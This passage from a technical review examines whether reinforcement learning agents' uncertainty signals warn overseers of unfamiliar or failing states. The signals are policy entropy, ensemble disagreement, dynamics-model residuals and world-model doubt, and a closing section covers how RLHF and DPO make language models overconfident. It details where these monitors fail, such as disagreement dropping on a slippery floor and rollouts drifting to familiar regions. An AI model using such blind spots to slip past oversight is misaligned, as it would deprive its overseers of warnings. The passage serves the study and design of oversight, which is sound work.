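For many robots, entropy carries no information about the situation. Their actions are continuous quantities, such as speeds and turning angles, and PPO represents them with a bell curve. The network computes the centre of this curve from the observation, but in the standard version the width is a separate number that is the same for every observation, as Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A bell curve's entropy depends only on its width, so the entropy is the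 same in every state and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any kind of error or novelty.

Flögel and colleagues had the network compute the width from the observation. In one of their three training scenarios, robots trained this way never reached their goal. Training became stable after the researchers capped the width and added a loss that pulled it towards zero as training progressed. The robots did best when the network also used dropout. With the added loss, the width depends on both the situation and that loss, much as the entropy in the two-action example depends on the bonus.

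### Entropy on new levels

By these arguments, entropy does not measure doubt, but it might still be higher in unfamiliar states. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, using PPO on CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels where the agent has to reach a coin at the far right. They reasoned that acting well usually means acting non-randomly, so training should reduce entropy in the states it covers and leave it higher elsewhere.

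They trained 40 policies for 2.5 million steps each, with a different set of four levels for each policy, and kept only the 8 whose return converged to the maximum. For each of these, they collected about 20,000 game images, half from its four training levels and half from new levels. They checked whether the policy's entropy separated the two halves, both after its first update and after full training. For comparison, they fitted three separate novelty detectors to images from the training levels.

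| Signal | Median AUROC | Range over 8 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Entropy after full training | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Separate detectors | 0.65 to 0.69 | |

Entropy fell during training, as the researchers had predicted. But the fully trained policy, which an engineer would deploy, usually did worse than the separate detectors. The paper's claim that its method is reliable is based on the early snapshot, which had barely begun to learn the game. An engineer could save that snapshot and run it beside the finished policy, but it would then be an added signal.

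The test also treats every new level as something to detect, even one the policy can play well. Low entropy is appropriate on such a level, and Sedlmeier and colleagues name this as an open problem. The AUROC of 0.63 is for detecting novelty, so it could understate or overstate how useful entropy is to an overseer who cares about mistakes.

They attribute the decline to the network first learning general features of the game and later concentrating on those that affect reward. A later experiment supports this. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a PPO agent with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent's action probabilities rarely indicated uncertainty at the misplaced coin, and mostly did so at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin. The researchers also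 trained helpers, with access to the changed levels, to decide when an expert should take over. A helper given the game image called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. A helper given only the agent's internal features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. Those features apparently do not represent the coin, which the agent never needed to detect during training.

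Tests that used entropy to decide when an agent should ask for help give no reason to overturn the 2020 result. In the CoinRun experiment, asking at random worked better than using entropy. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* that no method performed best in more than 3 of 19 environments. But scores based on action probabilities significantly outperformed one separate novelty detector in 10 of the 19, so entropy is not always the weaker option. One result from reinforcement learning on language models is more favourable to entropy. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls further on questions rewarded in training than on unseen ones.

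### Disagreement between policies

An engineer can compare several policies instead of reading the entropy of one. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested this in four simulated robot tasks and four Atari games. The team built sets of four sub-models in several ways, including ordinary ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, dropconnect and Masksembles. Dropconnect switches off random weights, whereas dropout switches off random units. Masksembles switches off units in a shared network using four fixed patterns, and a setting controls how much the patterns overlap.

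For the robots, new states came from simulations with altered gravity, friction or body dimensions. For the games, they came from recordings of advanced levels that the agents had not reached. The researchers compared the entropy of the averaged policy with the spread of the sub-models' action scores. On Atari, the AUROC values were as follows:

| Signal | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
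|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best version | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement, Masksembles | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement, ordinary ensemble | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The table gives entropy's best result across the methods, and even that was no better than guessing in any game. The bonus weight was 0.2 in Seaquest and 0.01 in the other games, so the same entropy would not mean the same thing in all four. Disagreement between sub-models often worked much better, but only when they shared most of a network. On the robot tasks, Masksembles scored 0.70 to 0.85, while dropout scored below 0.5 on two of the four.

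These signals also reduced performance. Masksembles earned less reward than plain PPO in seven of the eight environments, usually by a moderate amount. Ordinary ensembles barely learned, scoring 989 against plain PPO's 5,190 on the four-legged robot Ant, and 123 against 3,899 on Seaquest. Their best detection score, 0.98 on a walking robot, came from a collapsed policy whose familiar states had almost no variety, so anything else was easy to detect.

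*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) supports using disagreement rather than entropy, though it does not test policy-gradient training. It studies robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The best measure of disagreement between two policies had a rank correlation of 0.75 with failure across tasks, compared with 0.43 for the action entropy of one policy. But this advantage depends heavily on how disagreement is measured, since another measure reached only 0.37.

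The gap was smaller in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Disagreement between slightly altered copies of a model detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the spread of one model's sampled actions. Vision-language-action policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, which does not drive probabilities to 1 the way reward does. This may be why the spread of a single policy was so much more informative here than on Atari.

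### Why on-policy training makes ensembles difficult

PPO is on-policy, so it learns from actions chosen by the current policy and then discards them. As a PPO agent improves, it stops taking its early detours and its network can forget what it learned there, whereas a value-based agent with a replay buffer keeps training on them. Bykovets and colleagues therefore count only a narrow band of states along the final policy's usual routes as familiar. A state the agent handled well early in training may be outside that band by the end. An engineer who sets an alarm threshold should use fresh runs of the finished policy, because records from earlier in training include places that are no longer familiar to the agent.

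This also creates a conflict within an ensemble. Disagreement is useful only if the members differ, but members that differ choose different actions, and each one then learns from data that the others produced. The two-action example shows the danger. Suppose one member answers "yes" half the time and learns from the answers of another that says "yes" only 10% of the time. With the raw reward and no correction, its average update is

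$$0.1\cdot 0.6\cdot 0.5 \;-\; 0.9\cdot 0.4\cdot 0.5 \;=\; -0.15,$$

instead of the +0.05 it would get from its own answers. It learns to prefer the worse answer simply because it sees that answer rewarded more often. Multiplying each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities corrects the average, but each rare "yes" then has a weight of 5, which makes the updates noisy. PPO also works best when this ratio stays near 1. In practice, it subtracts a baseline from the reward, which reduces the problem in this small example but does not make the other member's data its own.

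Bykovets and colleagues put the experience of all four members into a shared buffer, so each member produced only a quarter of its own training data. They suspect this is why the ordinary ensembles failed. The members of a Masksembles network share most of their weights, so they behave more alike. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) found the same kind of harm with ensembles of ten across 55 Atari games and four robot tasks. Individual members could perform much worse than an agent trained alone, because they produced little of their own data and learned inefficiently from the rest.

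Training the members separately avoids the shared data, but their actions may then combine badly. When Bykovets and colleagues trained members this way on a swimming task, the members scored 171 on average when acting alone, but 0.38 when the researchers combined their actions. Averaging two good swimming styles does not necessarily produce another good one. The members also disagree in familiar states because they have learned different solutions, so a reviewer would receive many alarms about harmless differences in style.

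Flögel and colleagues also trained ensemble members separately, and compared them with dropout as a trigger for a simulated robot moving among people. If uncertainty was high and a person was close, the robot switched to a cautious collision-avoidance program. The table gives the share of collisions that each version prevented, compared with a robot that never switched:

| Change to the environment | Dropout | Ensemble |
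|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

The researchers chose the thresholds after studying how uncertainty responded to these changes, so the figures are probably optimistic for other changes. The trigger also used distance, and the comparison does not show how many collisions a rule based on distance alone would have prevented. Still, both methods had the same advantage, and dropout did better in every row.

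### The critic as a second source

PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from each state so that the update can tell better-than-expected actions from worse ones. Like a Q-value, a single critic's output is an amount of reward and doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. But several critics can disagree, and their disagreement can be measured even when the policy's entropy is constant.

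Standard PPO has one critic, so *AdaGamma* (2026) adds a second value network to measure disagreement. Soft actor-critic, another popular algorithm, already has two critics, which makes their disagreement close to a built-in signal. *BCPPO* (2026) adds an ensemble of critics that predict future costs and uses their disagreement to make the policy update more cautious. Both papers use disagreement to guide learning, not to warn an overseer about a finished agent.

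Bykovets and colleagues tested disagreement about values as a warning of new states. With Masksembles, it detected them with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 on the robot tasks and 0.58 to 0.82 on Atari, about as well as disagreement about actions did. With separately trained members, the AUROC was only 0.16 to 0.34 in the four environments they tried, so the critics disagreed more about familiar states than about new ones. A likely reason is that each critic estimates the return of its own policy. If one agent usually earns 2,000 points and another 1,000, their critics should disagree in familiar states even if both are right.

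The better results also need some caution. The value signal on Ant was also high at the start of each episode, when the robot was still in the air and no action made much difference. The altered simulations ran for only 100 steps, so these early moments may have made up a larger share of each run than they did in the familiar simulations.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much timing can affect a detector's results. They compare each score after a change with the score at the same step of an unchanged twin episode. In their group's earlier benchmark, this reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. When late steps were compared with early ones, as in the older method, eight of fifteen detectors found a change in episodes where nothing had changed. Their benchmark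 covers many types of detector but not policy entropy, so the results from 2020 and 2022 have not yet been tested with this stricter method.

Critics can also be trained to disagree. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that pushes critics away from their usual targets on data from altered simulations. The agents learn from stored data, so the method doesn't need fresh experience as PPO does. In tests that changed Ant's mass, the method separated familiar from new conditions at all three stages of training. One existing critic ensemble separated them clearly at the second stage but rarely at the third, and two others confused them throughout.

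The researchers then used critic disagreement to decide whether a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and measured how much the new policy's critics disagreed about those recordings. Disagreement was above the threshold for a policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed weight. It fell below the threshold after further training with up to 3 kg, and the robot then carried a 3 kg load over three kinds of floor without failing. The trials used only the accepted policy, so they do not show that the rejected one would have failed. The researchers also applied the check to a whole set of recordings before deployment, so an overseer who wants to stop a single bad action would have to test the same signal step by step.

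## Does an agent with a model of the world know when that model is wrong?

The predictions of a model-based agent's learned model of the world, or dynamics model, can be checked against the next real state. Q-values and action probabilities cannot be checked this directly, because the target for a Q-value consists partly of the network's own estimates and an action probability is not a forecast.

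The observed residual is the difference between the state the model predicted and the state that followed. It is available only after the agent has acted. To get a warning beforehand, an engineer can train several dynamics models and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Before the action and after it

Suppose M dynamics models predict the next states ŝ₁ to ŝ_M for state s and action a. With s̄ for their average prediction and s′ for the real next state, the two signals are

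$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat s_m - \bar s\rVert^2, \qquad \text{squared residual} = \lVert s' - \bar s\rVert^2.$$

For example, three models predict how many centimetres a block will move when a robot pushes it:

| Situation | Predictions | Real distance | Disagreement | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar block and floor | 9.8, 10, 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
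| Unfamiliar block | 6, 10, 14 | 11 | 10.7 | 1 |
| Familiar block, floor now slippery | 9.8, 10, 10.2 | 16 | 0.03 | 36 |

Disagreement is the same in the first and third rows because the models received the same inputs and the formula for disagreement does not include the real next state. If the physics changes while the scene looks the same, disagreement cannot change, however many models there are. It can change only once the new physics leads to unusual states, or if the models also receive recent history that reveals the change.

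The two signals add up to the models' average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat s_m - s'\rVert^2 = \text{disagreement} + \text{squared residual}.$$

Disagreement therefore never exceeds that average error, but it can fall far below it when all the models make the same mistake.

The residual comes too late to stop the action that caused it. Like the TD error, it also stays high when outcomes are noisy, however much the model has learned. Probabilistic dynamics models reduce this problem by predicting a distribution over next states. The residual can then be the distance from the real state to the nearest of several samples from that distribution. Finally, the residual stays low even in unfamiliar territory if each step is still easy to predict.

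### How planners use disagreement

A planner tries out actions in an imagined rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next. The planner can't check these predictions against real states during the rollout, so it relies on the model's own uncertainty estimates. PETS, a method from 2018, samples many trajectories from an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models, so the predicted outcome of a plan reflects the uncertainty at each step.

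*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) summarises three methods from 2020 that use such an estimate of uncertainty to guide an agent. MOPO and MOReL both learn a policy from recorded data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward r, giving r − λu, where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is the weight of the penalty. MOReL ends the rollout in a heavily penalised state once the models disagree too much. Plan2Explore instead rewards the agent for reaching states where the models disagree, because it can learn most there.

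MOReL needs disagreement to be higher for risky steps than for safe ones. A penalty like MOPO's also depends on the size of the disagreement. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested both properties on a published dynamics model that predicts a four-legged robot's body measurements, such as joint velocities. The model's designers use the disagreement among its five prediction heads as a MOPO-style penalty.

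Over rollouts of 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error and ranked errors better than a count of steps did. But disagreement was far too small to match the size of the error. The measured values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated bell curve.

The spread between the five heads' predictions is too small partly because the heads share 89% of their parameters. The program also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, so their spread never reflects the error that has built up from earlier steps. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A single correction factor would not fix the original spread, because it was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after a hundred.

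The same model shows how a training loss can destroy a built-in signal. Each head also outputs a standard deviation σ for the noise around its prediction μ, but the loss is the squared error of a sample drawn from that bell curve. For a real value y, its expected value is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the world is. This is the same collapse that occurs in evidential networks without a penalty. Singh studied one robot with one gait and ten 20-second recordings, and trained no policy, so the cost of the undersized penalty is unknown.

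### A benchmark with nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared both signals with six other detectors on LunarLander. They fitted every detector to 30 normal runs, then tested nine faults, each introduced at step 166 in 20 runs of up to 500 steps. Five faults altered the recorded observations, such as by adding sensor noise or delaying the readings. The other four acted on the live simulation, such as by jamming the engine control or enlarging every movement. For AUROC and false alarms, they used the comparison with unchanged twin episodes described earlier.

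| Detector | Mean AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model residual | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent time steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Rarity of the state | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
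| Divergence of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The residual was the most accurate on average but the slowest to raise an alarm. The delay comes largely from its threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most other detectors used a high percentile. Runs without any alarm also count as 334 steps, the time left after the fault began. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The false-alarm column shows that even the best detector flagged 38% of normal steps when it caught 95% of faulty ones.

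The averages also hide large differences between faults. The residual had an AUROC of 0.927 when the simulation made every movement 2.2 times as large, but only 0.608 when it made them 1.15 times as large. When the enlargement applied only while the agent was calling for the main engine, the residual was still the best detector, but its AUROC was 0.636 and its average delay was the full 334 steps. For a jammed engine control, the rarity of the state worked best, with an AUROC of 0.919, because repeating the wrong action soon put the lander in unusual positions. Such changes in the states probably also helped disagreement, which cannot respond to a change in dynamics until the states look different.

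The agent flying the lander was a DQN, which has no dynamics model. The researchers fitted the dynamics models afterwards, using only recordings of its flights. The best signal in this comparison therefore came from outside the agent's own training, and an engineer could attach the same detector to a policy-gradient agent. The residual is an added signal in a DQN, but it is nearly built into a model-based agent, which already makes the prediction and only has to compare it with the outcome. This benchmark covers one trained policy in one game, but Mittag and colleagues later tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each.

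Their new detector compares how likely a step is under a forward dynamics model and under a model that runs backwards in time. It reached an average AUROC of 0.958 on the four faults that they could use in every environment. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC that was not significantly different, and it raised alarms sooner, so the researchers recommend that version.

The gains came from simpler additions. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040, and comparing each score with its normal level at that point in the episode raised it by 0.009. The full detector took 1.7 microseconds per step, against 222 for the residual detector from the first benchmark, so it needs little compute even for a fast-moving robot.

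### Rollouts in learned image features

Robots with cameras need another kind of dynamics model. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the dynamics model predicts the next features instead of the next image. Disagreement measures the distance between predictions in this learned space, which may not match distance in the physical world.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined the dynamics model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of model-based agents. They used four simulated control tasks and trained five extra predictors to measure disagreement. They ran 50-step imagined rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, decoded the body positions from the features, and compared them with the positions in a simulation of the same actions.

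Prediction errors grew along the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. But disagreement among the five predictors stayed low after familiar starts, and it began high after unfamiliar ones and quickly fell to the same low level. Plots of the rollouts suggest that the predictions drift towards regions that were common in training, where the predictors agree, regardless of what the real body would do. By contrast, an ensemble on low-dimensional states made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement was high.

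The researchers picked the unfamiliar starts because disagreement was highest there, so they could expect it to decline somewhat. That cannot explain why errors grew in rollouts from familiar starts without any rise in disagreement. The imagined rollouts also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that this is because a trained agent also does well in the familiar regions. A planner would then receive an optimistic forecast along with a low uncertainty estimate. The researchers observed the drift itself in plots and do not formally explain its cause.

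Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar weakness in a different design, with five predictors on top of one frozen image encoder. When a policy for the task chose the actions, disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero.

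Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. This improved the ranking slightly in the family of models on which Vakalis developed it. When applied unchanged to two other families, it reduced the correlation with error from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Distance alone did much worse than disagreement in both. An engineer would therefore have to test both disagreement and any correction to it on the world model in use.

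A residual that measures distance between features can mislead too, because it can look harmless overall while the important part is wrong. In a running task, Vakalis compared the real and predicted effects of different actions after five steps. The predicted change across all features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But the part that encodes the runner's speed pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The predicted effects on speed were worse than a forecast of no effect. An overseer who cares about speed should therefore compare predicted speed with measured speed.

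### The slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak directly tested how disagreement between predictors responds to physical changes. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder. In the task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. They trained three predictors and fitted a probe that reads the block's position from the features, so they could express errors in pixels of movement. They then compared 200 rollouts with rollouts that were identical except for a change halfway through. Before each prediction, the predictors received the three latest real frames, so their input could show the effects of a change.

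Each figure is a multiple of the level without the change:

| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, at once | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no real change | not given | 1.13 |

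On the slippery floor, disagreement fell while the error nearly tripled. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal rollouts, disagreement flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. Changing the lights raised disagreement more than either change in friction did. The predictors' inputs did not yet show the shove when it happened, so disagreement could not have changed then, but two steps later it had fallen to 0.74. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the residual flagged 85% of rollouts at the moment of the shove.

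Disagreement did carry information under normal conditions. One step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. By the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22, so disagreement was much weaker at separating better predictions from worse ones. Disagreement kept growing along these rollouts, unlike in Dreamer, so drift towards familiar regions does not seem to explain the decline.

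To find out why the slippery floor went undetected, Khan and Šiljak first checked whether the features contained any trace of it. They contained some, since a small classifier could tell slippery-floor frames from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77. Khan and Šiljak then replaced the predictors' two earlier input frames with copies of the current one. This removes all visible motion, which should matter when a block is sliding, yet errors barely changed, by a factor of 0.975 for the original DINO-WM model and 1.017 to 1.028 for their own three predictors. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another rollout raised errors by 6% to 65%. The predictions therefore depend on what the earlier frames contain, but hardly on how the block moved between them.

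The training data probably explains this. Friction never varied in it, and the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame. Training didn't reward inferring friction from motion, so none of the three predictors learned to do it, and nothing made their predictions differ when the floor changed. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, and that the predictors need to infer the current dynamics from recent movement, as some walking robots already do. Training with several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but the same failure might occur with some other property that never varied in training.

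This account explains why disagreement didn't rise, but it explains less well why disagreement fell. Disagreement normally increased with the block's movement, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen even if the predictors held no information about friction.

The ensemble also had only three predictors, trained for about 5% of the original model's steps, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as high. Every pair of predictors showed the same pattern, and the tests that removed motion gave the same result on the original model, which supports the causal account. But disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so the fall to 0.77 comes entirely from the three weaker predictors. The experiment covers one task and one world model, and nobody has yet run the more varied ensemble that the researchers expect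 to fail. The result is strong evidence that low disagreement can be dangerously misleading, but a poor basis for predicting how often this happens in other systems.

### Signals from a single agent

Some agents can produce a warning without an ensemble. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from agents that have both a dynamics model and a value function like PPO's critic. Such an agent can estimate the value of a state directly, or use the model to look k steps ahead and apply the value function there:

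$$\hat v_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{i+1} + \gamma^k\, \hat v(s_k)\right].$$

Here r and s_k are the rewards and the state that the model predicts. If the model and the value function are both correct, the value estimate is the same for every k, so the standard deviation across several values of k can serve as an uncertainty signal.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.9, and the value function assigns 10 to every familiar state. From a familiar state, looking one step ahead gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and looking two steps ahead also gives 10. Now suppose the value function assigns only 4 to an unfamiliar state, and the model predicts that the next step leads back to familiar states. The value function's own estimate is then 4, while the one-step and two-step estimates are both 10, so the standard deviation of the three is 2.8.

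Filos and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli on five games with program-generated levels. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on the unseen levels fell and the agent's scores there improved. These results are averages, so they don't show how well a threshold on inconsistency would identify individual failures.

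The signal also shares a weakness with ensembles, because a model and a value function can make matching errors. This is a particular risk in Dreamer, which trains its value function only on rollouts from its own model and so pushes the two towards agreement. Khan and Šiljak mention inconsistency as a possible alternative to disagreement. But inconsistency also uses only the agent's own predictions from the current state, so a change in friction would not affect it until that state reflected the change.

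Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose changing how the world model learns. Their system, LucidWM, applies to models that describe each state with a set of categorical variables. For each variable, the network outputs one score per category. LucidWM turns these scores into non-negative amounts of evidence with a total of S, and defines the doubt about the next state as

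$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where W is a fixed constant. With W = 2, total evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, and total evidence of 2 gives 0.5. An extra loss pulls the evidence towards zero, while the ordinary prediction loss is supposed to hold it up for combinations of state and action that occurred in training.

This is a form of evidential network, so the earlier objection applies to it. As Wen and colleagues explain, the prediction loss does not determine the total evidence within a certain range, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on the weight the engineer gives the extra loss.

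The system also multiplies trust, which is roughly 1 − u, along an imagined rollout. A single step with a doubt of 0.5 halves the trust in everything after it, even if later predictions drift into a familiar region where doubt is low. This makes sense given the pattern in Dreamer, but it works only if doubt rises before the drift. In one test, dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when steps were ranked by their individual doubt. Much of this advantage comes from depth, because trust falls along the rollout and later predictions are usually worse. Among steps at the same depth, dropping the least trusted still removed up to 23% of the error on three control tasks.

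The researchers added the method to four world models and compared it with other uncertainty signals. In a maze, they opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. LucidWM's doubt signal separated views of the new room from familiar views with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96. The entropy of the standard models' predictions scored only 0.31 to 0.40 on three of the four, so it was usually lower in the new room than in familiar places. When the researchers replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones, doubt rose on every task. On one walking task it rose to 1.3 times its normal level, and with another model's version of that task it rose to 5.6 times.

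In a maze with a repainted dead end, they also made the agent turn around whenever its doubt stayed high for three frames. It reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without this trigger. That is only one pair of runs, but across two altered mazes, 143 of the 145 triggers occurred inside a changed room. These tests changed rooms, wall colours and actions, but not friction or weight, so they do not show whether LucidWM would detect the slippery floor.

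## What does preference training do to confidence?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, fits a reward model to human raters' choices and then uses it to train the language model with a policy-gradient method. Neither step rewards the language model for matching its probabilities to the chance that its answers are right.

### What a reward model's probability means

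Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, raters prefer an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A reward gap of 0.2 between two answers means a predicted 55% chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises log loss on the raters' choices, so these probabilities can be well calibrated, but they don't measure whether an answer is true. If 70% of raters prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, a perfect reward model gives the false answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Raters also often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and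 colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60% to 75%.

A single reward score is even harder to interpret, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training leaves the constant added to each prompt's scores undetermined. An overseer who sends every answer that scores below a threshold to a reviewer may be reacting to the prompt rather than the answer.

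### How the reward changes the probabilities

The policy-gradient stage maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's own answers, and b is the weight of the penalty. Combining the reward and the penalty under one logarithm gives

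$$J(\pi) = b\log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The best possible model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/b) and then rescaled.

In the earlier example, the inputs have the label "yes" 60% of the time, and the average rewards for the two answers differ by 0.2. A calibrated reference model gives "yes" odds of 1.5. With b = 0.1, the formula multiplies these odds by e², or 7.39, which makes them 11.1 and raises the probability from 60% to 92%. The entropy bonus with the same weight gave 88%, because it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a fifty-fifty reference model.

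The result can be more extreme when the reward comes from raters. If they prefer "yes" in 60% of comparisons and the reward model learns this exactly, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405. At b = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹¹, so the probability of "yes" rises to 99%. The reference model and the reward model are both perfectly calibrated here, but combining them this way produces an overconfident model.

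Reward errors grow in the same way. If a reward model scores a wrong answer 0.1 too high, the answer's odds rise by a factor of 2.7 at b = 0.1 and 148 at b = 0.02. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting loss of true reward depends exponentially on the error divided by b. It also calculates the highest reward any model could earn at a given distance from the reference model. In summarisation and safety tasks, two policy-gradient methods and DPO all fell well short of that maximum. The formula therefore describes the target of training better than it describes a finished model's probabilities, and an engineer can't count on dividing those by exp(r/b) to recover the reference model's probabilities.

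### Why DPO can go further

DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = b log(π\*/π_ref) + b log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the log loss on the raters' choices becomes

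$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr], \qquad m = b\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - b\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If "yes" wins 55% of a very large number of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap between "yes" and "no" is 0.2. This again gives 92% in the example.

A real dataset may contain each pair only once, with one label. The loss on that pair falls whenever m rises, and it has no minimum. If the probability starts at 60% and b = 0.1, it reaches 99.6% when m is 0.5. By then the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.474, so training still raises the probability. The penalty weight b changes how quickly this happens but sets no limit. In practice, the end of the run or similar pairs with the opposite label limit the rise. A separate reward model can overfit single labels too, but once its scores are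 fixed, the KL penalty gives the policy a finite optimum.

The DPO loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability can go to text that no rater has seen. DPO's objective therefore does not prevent the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in Mistral-7B after DPO.

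### Repairing the scale with one temperature

The damage is easy to repair if the reward gap between two answers is always c times the reference model's log-odds. Preference training then multiplies the log-odds by 1 + c/b, and temperature scaling restores the original probabilities by dividing the log-odds by the same number.

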